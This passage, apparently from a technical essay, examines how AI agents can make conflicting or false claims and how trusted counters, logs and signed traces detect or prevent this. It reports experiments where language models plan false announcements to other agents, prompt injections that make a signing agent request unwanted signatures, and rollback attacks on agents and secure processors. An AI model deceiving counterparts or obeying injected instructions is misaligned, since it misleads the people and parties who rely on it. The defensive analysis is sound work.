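The agent may also prefer to say nothing, and it can leave a slot unfilled. If both buyers would take a chance on licence 42 without information, the agent earns $3,000 from the buyer the licence suits and $1,000 from the other by staying silent (assuming that a disappointed buyer complains as much as a deceived one). That is more than it would earn by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons describe a similar case, in which a boss wants two candidates for one promotion to stay with the firm and therefore tells neither who will get it.

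A laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, gives the theory some support. Senders conveyed more information in games where the theory allows truthful communication, and a second audience changed what they communicated. However, the exact rules depend on the simple model. With only two possible facts, a speaker who can be honest with each listener in private can also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three kinds of speaker, private messages can convey information even where no public statement is credible.

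### Announcing one move and making another

Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, which might keep an agent honest when it meets the same partners again. In *When Agents Lie* (ICML 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested this with language models. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, and then the agents took turns announcing their moves to the whole group. After reading all the announcements, each agent chose its actual move. The agents then saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness.

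Everyone received the same announcements, so nobody equivocated, and a trusted counter would have certified every announcement. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, an agent bargains with each supplier separately and could tell them different things.

One of the six games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, and a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Switching to the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment but only $1.20 to the diner's own share of the bill, so each diner gains by switching, regardless of what the others order. If all five order the expensive dish, each ends up with $2, compared with $3 if all order the cheap one. Each diner also wants the others to order the cheap dish, so it has a reason to announce "cheap" whatever it plans to order.

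In this game, agents in groups made up only of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, acted against their announcements 96.7% of the time. In nearly all these cases, the agent had already described the deviation in its private plan. Shi and colleagues report that more than 90% of deviations were planned in the conditions with the most deception.

Comparing an announcement with the agent's private plan shows whether the announcement was false when the agent made it. Comparing it with the agent's move shows whether the agent did what it announced. The table shows how often each combination occurred in groups that used a single model.

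| Model and game | True and kept | False but kept | True but broken | False and broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma (one player must bear a cost or all lose) | 52.4% | 18.4% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, El Farol Bar (going out pays only if fewer than half go) | 41.4% | 22.0% | 9.6% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

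All four combinations occurred, and the same model was honest in one game and deceptive in another. Broken announcements weren't always harmful. Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model, broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Its groups earned an average of $2.99 per agent, while the GPT groups earned $2.00.

Repeated play sometimes made announcements more truthful without improving behaviour. In the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish, but now mostly announced that they would. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements more often over time, from 10% in the first round to 33% in the last.

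The clearest losers were agents that took announcements at face value. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent playing with four Claude agents earned $0.02 a round when it announced first, while the others averaged $2.62. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else, it lost $0.10 a round. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated announcements as commitments and the other models did not. But two Llama agents playing with three GPT agents earned more than the GPT agents did. Still, a buyer's agent that treats a certificate as a commitment would be vulnerable to the same kind of loss.

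The test conditions probably encouraged deception. Shi and colleagues instructed agents to maximise their outcome, asked separately for a planned move and a planned announcement, and stressed at the end of the instructions that the agent was now choosing its "ACTUAL" action in private. They also warn that the written plans may not reflect what drove the models, and they advise against using the rates they measured as estimates for deployed systems.

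### Validators that follow the rules and are still wrong

A committee of independent checkers can certify a mistake even when it follows its procedure perfectly, though a buyer might trust it more than one agent's announcement. He and Yu (2026) explain why in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. In their example, an operator asks to give a software account write access to a live system. Several AI validators read the same request and evidence, follow the voting rules and sign one vote each. Enough of them approve for the request to receive a certificate, even though it crosses a security boundary the system was supposed to keep.

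Classical theory assumes that every non-Byzantine participant follows the procedure and applies the rules correctly. That is reasonable for a program that checks whether an account has enough money, but a language model that judges whether a request is safe can follow the procedure and still misjudge the request. He and Yu prove that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. Suppose a committee has no Byzantine members, but enough members approve a bad request by mistake. The certificate then passes every check. Counting the votes differently doesn't help, because a good request could receive identical votes.

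He and Yu derive conditions for a committee of N validators that issues a certificate once q of them approve. At most e non-Byzantine validators wrongly approve the same bad request, and at most u non-Byzantine validators fail to approve a good one. Both limits hold with a chosen probability.

- q > f + e prevents a certificate for a bad request.
- 2q − N > f prevents two conflicting certificates.
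- q ≤ N − f − u allows a good request to succeed.

With N = 10, f = 2, e = 3 and u = 1, one condition requires at least six approvals, another at least seven, and the third at most seven, so the committee must set q to seven.

Only the second condition concerns equivocation. If trusted counters limited even Byzantine validators to one vote per decision, two conflicting certificates couldn't share a signer, and 2q > N would be enough to rule them out. The committee could then require six or seven approvals. But if e rises to five, the first condition requires eight approvals and the third still allows at most seven, so no threshold works, with or without counters.

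The size of e depends on how alike the validators are. If a shared blind spot makes seven copies of one model approve a certain bad request 2% of the time, a committee with q = 7 will certify it at least that often, and adding more copies won't lower that rate. Models from different companies may also share training data or sources, so He and Yu want operators to measure e on cases with known answers. An average from such tests can still mislead if an attacker picks requests after learning which models are on the committee. He and Yu conclude that a committee needs something besides agreement, such as a program that checks the rule directly, independent evidence or a justified limit on e.

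### Why a signing device certifies whatever it receives

A trusted counter can't supply that evidence, because it sees only a hash.

Language models make this limitation more serious because an attacker can manipulate a model through the text it reads. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, studied agents that use a signing key inside a protected chip. The chip stops a thief from copying the key, but an agent with a valid session can have the chip sign anything. A prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a document or email, can make the agent request a signature its operator never wanted. Security engineers call the chip a confused deputy in this case because it uses its authority for the wrong party.

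Sambrook and Sovio put several checks in front of the chip. The software verifies the agent's identity and session, limits what it may sign and how often, and compares the document's hash with one the operator registered beforehand. A second language model judges whether the request fits the user's instruction, and doubtful cases go to a person. They ran 48 attacks on each of three models without these checks and 48 with them. Attacks succeeded in 26 of 144 trials without the checks (18.1%) and in none with the full set.

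The result depends on the operator registering the right document's hash before the agent reads anything. Any other document then fails the comparison, so the absence of successful attacks follows from the design as long as the software works. A quarter of the attacks tried to steal the key, which was in an ordinary file in the unprotected version of those trials. Excluding those attacks, the protection reduced successful attacks from 18 of 108 to none. Sambrook and Sovio also told the models to follow all instructions, and they left a fourth model out of the total because it refused almost every injection on its own.

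An operator who tells an agent to sign whatever in the inbox needs signing has no hash to register, so a person must approve each signature. The second language model was little help, because it approved a substitute document in all 60 trials when the file had a plausible name, such as contract_v2_final_approved.txt. Attacks without a registered hash also had a 0% success rate, but that figure counts every referral to a person as a block, and a tired reviewer might approve some of those referrals.

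In the sale of licence 41, an instruction hidden in C's bid could make the agent certify an award to C even though B offered more. The slot would then make things worse for the seller, because the device would not certify the correct award in its place. The seller can't register the award's hash in advance, since nobody knows the winner until the bids arrive. The risk of hidden instructions is another reason to have an ordinary program certify the winner, provided the agent has no other way to reach the slot.

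These checks protect the seller from its own agent, but the seller can still deceive buyers by registering the hash of a false statement and getting the signature.

### Evidence the agent can't write

To check a claim about the past, a buyer needs a record from someone other than the agent. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, a format in which an agent attaches such records to its claims. It works as follows:

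1. The agent sends each tool call to a signing service outside its control. The service holds the keys and records the call in a log that the agent can't write.
2. For important calls, a separate gateway carries out the action and reports the result, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's account.
3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the records that support each claim, along with proof that they are in the log. The service signs the whole message.
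4. The receiver checks the signature and records, and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

A claim is proven only if someone other than the agent wrote the records that establish it. It is unproven if evidence is missing or comes only from the agent, even if the claim is true. It fails if it is malformed or the evidence contradicts it.

In Ghosh's example, one agent asks another to refund $120 and says that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for the order. The receiver has to check what Alice approved. An agent can choose the name of its own tool call, so it could name one "refund-81-approved" when Alice had only allowed it to read a file. The protocol therefore connects Alice's answer to the action she was asked about and checks that her answer covers the refund.

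Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies. It rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted ten. In all ten, the agent cited a software test that had passed, but the code had since changed and a later test had failed. A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712 lies in its plain form because it doesn't check such claims. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

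The guarantee also depends on an honest signing service. If the seller runs it, a dishonest seller can put false records in the log, so the buyers need an operator they all trust. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that even an intact record of a human approval doesn't show that the person understood the consequences.

The protocol can't prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. For example, it can't prove to C that the agent hasn't awarded licence 41 to anyone else, which is C's main concern about the licence. A named slot can prove this for certified awards, so slots and Proof-Carrying Messages complement each other.

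Detecting other omissions requires an independent list of what the log should contain. Brömme proposes measuring coverage, the share of expected events that have a validated record. If the bidding website counted five bids and the agent's log contains four of them, coverage is 80%. Taking the expected number from the agent's own log would hide the gap, because that total would also leave out the missing bid.

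### Intentions, opinions and forecasts

A log contains past events, so some of the agent's claims have no record that could prove them.

| The agent's claim | What an independent record can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Our software passed its tests." | It passed at a certain time | Whether it would pass now |
| "We will transfer the licence on Friday." | The agent made this promise | Whether the seller intends to keep it, and will |
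| "B is the more reliable buyer." | B's past payments | Whether they justify the opinion |
| "The licence will double in value next year." | The agent made this forecast | Whether it will come true |

The models in Shi and colleagues' experiment wrote the private plans themselves, so by Ghosh's standard the plans are only the agents' own reports, not records of intention.

B can protect itself against a broken promise without knowing what the seller intends. For example, the seller could give signed transfer documents to a lawyer, who releases them when B pays. B then depends on the lawyer instead of on the agent's sincerity.

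Opinions are harder to deal with. The agent can support its view of B with payment records, but another agent could read the same records and prefer C. A slot would at least stop the first agent from certifying to each buyer that the other is less reliable, if both buyers check the same slot.

Consistency has a clear benefit for forecasts, which can be checked once the date arrives. A dishonest adviser could tell half of 1,024 clients that a price will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeat the process with only the half that received the correct forecast. After ten rounds, one client would have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. If the adviser had to certify one forecast per round in a slot that every client checked, all the clients would see the same results, and an adviser who was only guessing would be wrong about half the time.

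## How the trusted component itself can fail

A slot can expose a dishonest adviser only while the component behind it works. The component depends on five conditions. The table shows what happens to licence 41 when one of them fails, assuming the sale notice has reserved slot 7 for that licence's award.

| What must hold | What happens to licence 41 otherwise |
|---|---|
| The counter never goes back | The seller certifies an award to B in slot 7, resets the counter and certifies an award to C in slot 7 |
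| The signing key never leaves the device | The seller signs as many awards as it likes on an ordinary computer |
| Nobody can duplicate the device | One copy certifies the award to B, and the other certifies the award to C |
| The maker's root key, which vouches for genuine devices, is in safe hands | Whoever has the root key can pass off any program as a genuine device |
| The device stays available | Nobody can certify an award, so even an honest seller can't complete the sale |

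If the device stops working, the seller loses a sale but nobody is deceived. Any other failure can leave B and C holding certificates for the same licence, with both certificates passing every check.

### How a rollback frees a used slot

A chip built as a counter can store its count in memory that survives a power cut. A protected environment inside an ordinary processor often has no such memory. A program in Intel's SGX, for example, loses its memory when it stops, so it has to save its state on the owner's disk. Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, describe how a dishonest owner can exploit this. If a protected program served as the counter for licence 41, the attack would go like this:

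1. The count stands at 6. The program encrypts its state and hands it to the seller's computer for storage.
2. The agent requests an award to B. The program certifies it in slot 7 and stores a new encrypted state with the count at 7.
3. The seller stops the program, which erases its memory, and starts it again.
4. The program asks for its saved state, and the seller supplies the older copy.
5. The program decrypts the copy, finds it authentic and continues from 6. Slot 7 is free again, and the agent gets a certificate for "licence 41 goes to C".

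Encryption keeps the seller from reading or changing the saved state, but an old copy still decrypts correctly. Remote attestation doesn't help C either, because the right program is running on genuine hardware.

The seller can also start two instances of the program from the same saved state and connect B to one and C to the other. Brandenburger and colleagues call this a forking attack. The clients can't detect it if they never contact each other and the hardware has no lasting memory.

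### Hardware counters, helpers and customers with a memory

One defence adds a small hardware counter that survives restarts. The program increases the counter whenever it saves its state, and writes the new value into the saved copy. After a restart, it compares the value in the copy with the counter. In the attack above, the copy would contain 6 and the counter would show 7, so the program would stop.

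An honest seller can run into the same refusal. If the power fails after the counter advances but before the program saves its new state to disk, the saved state will be behind the counter, just as it would be after a rollback. Some designs save the request first and process it again after a crash, but this works only if the second run gives the same output, which is easy to ensure for a counter program but hard for one that contains a language model.

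Hardware counters are also slow. Brandenburger and colleagues cite delays of 35 to 95 milliseconds per step, and in their tests, a database using a simulated counter completed only about 12 operations a second. Frequent use wears out the counter's memory, and an administrator must transfer the count when the program moves to another server. A seller with a few awards a day could tolerate these limits.

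Another defence spreads the count over several machines. In ROTE, protected programs on other servers store the latest state, and a restarting program retrieves it from them. Enough of these servers must be outside the seller's control, because a seller who ran them all could roll them all back. Each step also needs messages across the network. *Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2026) compares a voting protocol that uses ROTE with the paper's own protocol, which doesn't copy the components' state. Across European data centres, the ROTE version processed 41% fewer transactions, and each took 29% longer. With servers on two continents, it processed 52% fewer.

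Brandenburger and colleagues' own system, LCM, relies on the customers' memory instead. Each customer stores two values from its last request: a sequence number t and a hash h that summarises everything the program had done up to then. The next request includes both values, and the program compares them with its own record. If they match, it carries out the request, raises t by one and computes

h_new = hash(h ‖ o ‖ t ‖ i)

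where o is the request and i identifies the customer. If they don't match, it stops.

Suppose B receives its award at step 7, and the seller then rolls the program back to step 6 and gives C the award as a different step 7. C has never seen B's award, so it doesn't notice the rollback. When B next contacts the rolled-back copy, B's hash doesn't match and the program stops. To avoid that, the seller must keep serving B from a separate copy forever. LCM guarantees that a server can't reunite two customers it has separated without one of them noticing. Computer scientists call this fork-linearizability.

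B can get better protection by waiting before it pays. Under LCM, each customer learns which of its requests a majority of customers have seen, meaning that they have since completed later requests in the same history. With five bidders, B would pay only after at least three of them, including B, had seen its award. Two conflicting awards can't both reach that point, because any two groups of three share a bidder, who would notice the conflict. But if the other bidders have stopped sending requests, B waits indefinitely.

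LCM also assumes that all customers are honest, and they share one secret key for their messages. A bidder colluding with the seller could give the seller that key, allowing the seller to fake the other bidders' requests. LCM therefore suits the offices of one company better than rival bidders.

| Defence | When a rollback comes to light | Main costs | Whom C must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | At restart | Slow steps, wear, difficult moves between servers | The counter's maker |
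| Count replicated on other machines | At restart | Network messages for each step | Enough of the other machines' owners |
| Customers who remember (LCM) | When B contacts the wrong copy, perhaps after C has paid | About 45 extra bytes per message, and waiting for other customers | The other customers |

LCM is the fastest of the three. With requests grouped into batches, it ran at 72% to 98% of the speed of the same database without rollback protection. The sale of licence 41 doesn't need that speed, so a hardware counter is the better choice, because it keeps C from learning of anything too late.

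### When the agent goes back but the device doesn't

Even if a trusted device keeps its count, the agent using it can lose its memory. Agent frameworks, the software developers use to run agents, often save checkpoints so that an operator can return to an earlier point after an error. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this returns the agent's memory to that point but doesn't undo what the agent has since done elsewhere.

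In their example, an agent sends $500 to Bob with a random reference number. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it sends $500 again with a new reference number. The bank detects duplicates by reference number, so it treats the transfer as new and pays Bob a second time.

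Such safeguards rely on a program repeating a request exactly. A language model tends to write a slightly different request, which servers accept as new. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one.

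Another test covered single-use approvals. A dishonest employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, lets the agent delete it, and then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent again holds the approval but has no record of using it, and the employee tells it to delete another customer's data. This worked in both trials when the server checked only the approval's signature. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

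These tests were small and used one model, and a random reference number will almost certainly differ the second time, whatever program generates it. Conventional software avoids the duplicate by saving the number before sending the request. Still, Zheng and colleagues surveyed twelve agent frameworks and found reports of problems with the outside effects of agents' actions in all of them. Most of the problems were repeated actions, and no framework guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

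As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If only details such as the reference number have changed, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the action. If the recipient or amount has changed, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch. It also warns the agent about approvals already used. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be misled by a deceptive one.

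A named slot solves the problem for licence 41 without a second model. Suppose the agent certifies the award to B, goes back to an earlier checkpoint and then tries to certify either "B has won licence 41" or an award to C. The device refuses either text because the slot is already full. The agent's software should then fetch the original certificate.

The difference is that the agent invents the payment's reference number, whereas the sale notice fixes the slot. A bank could get similar protection by allowing only one payment per invoice number. ACRFence would still be useful for actions with no natural identifier, such as renting another server.

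### Attacks on protected processors

A seller that can break the protected environment itself may not need an old saved copy. Besides SGX, the main products are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. Researchers published several attacks on all three in 2025 and 2026, and some required little money or time.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A processor uses these keys to sign statements about which program it is running. With the keys, the researchers could sign such statements on an unprotected computer.

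*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different weakness in all three products, which encrypt a server's memory but don't check that it is current. An attacker can therefore make the processor accept old contents as new, which is the same rollback problem in the memory of a running machine. The researchers also forged attestation statements on TDX. They didn't demonstrate an attack on a counter, but a counter kept in such memory would need the check that these products lack.

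Other attacks need no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious cloud operator could forge SEV-SNP attestation statements using software alone, with a 100% success rate. HackMag's *RMPocalypse Vulnerability Compromises AMD SEV-SNP Security* describes another flaw that let attackers forge statements and restore earlier states.

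| Attack | Products | Access needed | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | SGX; Battering RAM also SEV-SNP | Physical access | Intel called the attacks outside the scope of its memory protection |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the server's software | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software | AMD acknowledged the flaw and rated it 5.9 out of 10 |
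| Fabricked (2026) | SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software and firmware | AMD issued firmware updates |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Intel and AMD called it outside their threat models |

Processor makers repair flaws that an attacker can exploit through software, but generally not those that require physical access. In its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Intel recommended a stricter memory mode against Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could forge attestation statements in that mode too.

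Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's physical security, but much less so for licence 41, where the party that might cheat owns the machine and can take its time opening it.

### What a stolen key can sign

If the seller extracts the counter's own signing key, it can bypass the counter and use a laptop to sign an award to B and an award to C, each with any slot number it likes. The theft also casts doubt on honest certificates, because B's certificate contains no trustworthy date and nobody can tell whether the counter signed it before the theft or the laptop signed it afterwards. B would be safer if it had left a copy with a third party on the day of the award.

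With a stolen attestation key, the seller can also falsely attest that a genuine counter program with a new signing key is running on protected hardware, when ordinary software holds that signing key. The stolen key doesn't have to come from the seller's own machine. In a similar demonstration, Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's attestation for an Nvidia graphics processor as their own.

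Buyers can limit this risk by accepting only the device key in the public sale notice. A false statement about another device then doesn't help the seller, unless the device in the notice was false from the start. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular processors in places known to be physically secure, and Intel says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. Either way, C has to trust the data centre's staff as well as the chip. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker could gain access through rogue technicians, tampering during delivery or government orders.

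SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a customer's attested connection from a genuine protected machine to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. C can avoid relying on the connection by checking the award's signature against the device key in the sale notice.

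Even with these precautions, the manufacturer must still be trusted. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one component that Intel signs. Anyone who controlled a manufacturer's root key could vouch for fake devices without touching a real one. To guard against that, the sale notice could require certificates for the same award from two devices by different manufacturers. Selling the licence twice would then require both to fail. But a single broken device, or a mistake that puts B's name in one slot and C's in the other, would block the sale.

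### When the device dies

If the device breaks after certifying the award, B is safe, because anyone can check a public-key signature without the device. If it breaks earlier, slot 7 stays empty and the sale stops.

A spare device with the same key would solve this, but a dishonest seller could use it to certify a second, conflicting award. A replacement with a new key is little better if the seller alone decides when to use it. The seller could certify the award to B, claim the device had failed, and certify an award to C on the replacement. Someone other than the seller should therefore announce the change of device and allow time for objections, so that B can present its certificate.

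When several companies keep a joint register of licences, they can vote on replacements. Decouchant and colleagues built two connected systems for this: Pallas, a protocol for agreeing on transactions, and Aegis, which controls which trusted components may take part. They allow for up to f Byzantine machines and up to u crashed trusted components at once, and require

N = 2f + 2u + 1

machines. One dishonest company and one crashed component call for five machines. Counting the crashed component as a second Byzantine machine under the 3f + 1 rule would call for seven.

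The attacker may crash trusted components, restart them from old saved states and run several copies of them, but it can't alter them or steal their keys. A restarted component gets back its vote as follows:

1. It generates a fresh random number as its identity and asks to rejoin.
2. The other machines vote on the request as if it were an ordinary transaction. If one machine submits several requests for the same session, only the first counts.
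3. At the start of the next session, Aegis activates the approved component.

Only one copy of the component on each machine has a random number on the approved list. The other machines ignore the rest, so at most one component per machine can vote in any round. A rollback may still succeed on a dishonest company's computer, but it doesn't produce a second vote.

This protection holds even if the trusted components on all the honest machines crash. The group then stops making decisions but never makes conflicting ones. To continue, it needs messages to arrive on time and components to recover faster than the attacker crashes them. Recovery after more than u simultaneous crashes also requires u to be at least f.

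In a test with seven machines, up to three components rejoined in each session. Throughput fell by up to 13%, and the average delay grew from 29 to 34 milliseconds. With 41 machines and 20 components rejoining, throughput fell by 69% and the delay tripled to 1.9 seconds. Both tests set f to zero, so they show how restarts affect performance but not how the system performs against dishonest machines. Decouchant and colleagues rely on proofs to show that the system protects against such machines.

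### A small counter or a whole protected computer

A larger trusted component can contain more programming errors, and its memory can also be harder to protect. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX processors protected up to 512 megabytes of memory, while the server versions cover up to a terabyte. To protect this much memory, Intel gave up the earlier version's defense against someone replacing current data with old data. A counter needs only a few bytes. If these stay inside the chip, the attacks on external memory described above cannot restore an old count, although the chip can still have other flaws.

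The attack record also favours small devices, but it's weak evidence. Protected processors are an attractive target because many companies depend on them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 18% of organisations already used this technology in production and another 57% were trying it out. Far fewer people have had a reason to attack CASH or TNIC, the dedicated counters described earlier, so a lack of published attacks is little evidence that they are secure. Both also rely on a shared secret key, so the theft of a single key does more damage.

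TNIC's clearer advantage over a protected virtual machine is that it is easier to verify. Its designers could state in a few sentences what the device must do and prove it for a model of the protocol. A protected virtual machine includes an operating system and millions of lines of code, and protecting an agent also requires covering its stored memory, its tools and often a graphics processor. Forough and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established a framework that joins these parts into one secure system for AI agents.

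A seller can run the agent in a protected environment and keep the key and the counter for licence 41 on a separate chip. An attacker who breaks into the environment may read the bids, or fill slot 7 with the wrong buyer if it is still empty, but can't get a second award from the chip. If the counter ran inside the protected environment, the same break-in could free slot 7 again.

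## Detecting and punishing equivocation without trusted hardware

If buyers distrust a seller's hardware, the seller can let its agent sign any message and rely on the signatures to prove any fraud once buyers B and C compare them. This takes only ordinary signing software, and the seller gains nothing by tampering with its own machine. But the agent can still sign a second, conflicting message, and C may have paid long before anyone notices.

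### What makes two signatures a proof

Two signed messages prove guilt only if an outsider can see that an honest agent would never have signed both. Each message therefore needs a slot, as it would with a counter, and the rules must say that an honest agent signs only one message per slot. Two different messages signed with the same key for the same slot then prove guilt, and a court doesn't have to interpret either one.

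The rule can also catch an honest agent. After returning to an earlier checkpoint, the agent may forget that it has signed the award to B and sign it again in different words. The two messages meet the test even though nobody was deceived. Without a counter to block the second signature, the agent's software has to keep a record that survives every restart and check it before signing. A thief with the agent's key can also produce the same evidence against an innocent seller. The messages show only that one key signed twice, so the parties should agree in advance that the key's owner is liable for whatever the key signs.

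The same idea works for a group that votes. Gramoli (2025) describes Polygraph, a 2019 protocol for the computers that run a blockchain. The computers reach agreement when they can, and if they end up disagreeing, the protocol identifies those responsible and produces a proof of fraud that anyone can pass on. This is possible because the votes overlap. If four companies keep a licence register and any three signatures make an entry final, two conflicting entries can both become final only if at least two companies sign both.

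### The Verified Execution Trace

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of proof into a system where agents pass a task along. A user gives the task to one agent. Each agent does the part it can and hands the rest to another agent of its choice, until one returns the result to the user. The agents have different operators, and nobody oversees the whole process.

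In their protocol, the Verified Execution Trace, each handover is a signed message containing:

- the task's identifier, the step number and a timestamp;
- the deadline and the list of permitted agents, both set by the user;
- the sender and the receiver;
- the work just completed and the work still to do;
- a hash of the previous message.

The sender passes on all the earlier signed messages too, and the hashes chain them together much as in A2M's log.

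The receiver then makes five checks:

1. It verifies the signature on the newest message or, in the stricter setting, every signature and hash in the chain.
2. It checks that the sender and receiver are the ones named and that both are on the user's list.
3. It verifies the user's original signed request and checks that nobody has changed the identifier, deadline or list.
4. It checks the time and the step number.
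5. It rejects the message if it has already accepted that step of that task.

The last check matters most for equivocation, because it ensures that an honest agent acts only once on each step and signs only one message for it. Laws and colleagues use this to prove that if an auditor holds two different, validly signed messages with the same task, step and sender, the sender is malicious, except with negligible probability. An honest sender would have signed at most one of them, so somebody would have had to forge the other or find two messages with the same hash.

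The task and step together serve as the slot, and a dishonest seller could exploit how they are chosen. The user picks the task's identifier, and Laws and colleagues assume that users are honest. A seller who is also the user could open one task for B and another for C. The two awards would then have different identifiers, so the theorem wouldn't apply. To prevent this, the sale notice would have to fix the identifier for licence 41. The receiver's name also causes a problem because it is part of the message. An agent that sends the same announcement separately to B and C signs two different messages for one step, which looks like equivocation. To stay within the rules, it would have to address a single message to all the buyers.

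The theorem also applies only once the auditor has both messages. Laws and colleagues consider an agent that forks a task by sending different versions of one step to two other agents. If both branches finish, the user receives two results for one task and forwards both traces to the auditor. If one branch stops early, the auditor can ask every agent on the user's list for all the traces it has seen. Honest agents comply, so the auditor obtains any version that reached one of them. Laws and colleagues write that the protocol "guarantees detection of forks, but not their prevention". Even detection requires a list of agents to ask, which the auditor lacks when a seller's agent emails strangers.

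Laws and colleagues tested the protocol on AgentNet, an existing system in which agents pass tasks along. The tasks came from HiddenBench, where each agent holds only part of the information needed for the answer. Each team had four workers running either OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, and the researchers made one randomly chosen worker malicious. They ran 13 attacks 100 times each, including false answers, needless detours and attempts to extract other agents' memories.

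The auditor's accusations included the attacker in 98% of cases on the traces from GPT-6.1 Sol. Four kinds of attack failed a cryptographic check, which implicated both the sender and the receiver because the auditor cannot tell whether the sender broke the rules or the receiver complained falsely. For the other nine kinds, a language model read a summary of the trace and named one agent. It was right about 97% of the time on average, but only 83% of the time when the attacker had falsified an intermediate result.

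None of the 13 attacks was a fork, so the 98% is not a detection rate for equivocation. The evidence that equivocation can be detected is the theorem. The instructions also told the model that exactly one agent was an adversary and that it had to pick one even if none looked guilty. That may suit a user who already suspects an attack, but the test doesn't measure how often the auditor would accuse an innocent agent after an ordinary mistake.

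The protocol's other guarantees assume that malicious agents don't collude, that messages between honest agents arrive and that the auditor is trustworthy. The proof from two signatures requires weaker assumptions, because anyone can check the pair once it is public, no matter who found it.

### Bringing the two versions together

The bidders can look for conflicts themselves. In a gossip protocol, each participant passes what it has received to a few others. How well this works depends on who received what. In a sale with 20 bidders, the rules might require the agent to announce the winner to everyone. If the agent tells C that C won and tells the other 19 that B won, C can discover the conflict by asking any honest bidder. If the rules require the agent to write only to the winner, it can tell both B and C that they won, and C has to find B to discover the conflict. Asking three of the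 other 19 bidders at random would reach B 16% of the time. C must also choose whom to ask without the seller's help, because a dishonest seller could supply fake bidders who confirm its story.

A public log gives everyone one place to look, and the best-known example protects websites. A browser recognises a bank's real site because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate linking the bank's name to a key. If the authority makes a mistake or hackers break in, an impostor may get a certificate for the bank's name without the bank knowing. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) describes public logs that address this problem. Browsers can require every certificate to appear in a log, and the bank can watch the logs for certificates it never ordered.

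The operator of such a log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. By signing the root, the operator commits to every entry. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. A log of 10,000 entries needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A consistency proof, which is also short, shows that a longer log begins with all the entries of a shorter one.

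The operator can still keep two trees, and show browsers one that includes the impostor's certificate and the bank one that doesn't. Both roots have genuine signatures, and each proof is correct for its own tree. This form of equivocation by the log operator is called a split view. Laurie notes in a later draft that comparing roots and consistency proofs exposes it. Two roots for the same number of entries must be identical. If the numbers differ, the operator must be able to prove that one log extends the other. Two signed roots that fail this test prove that the operator cheated.

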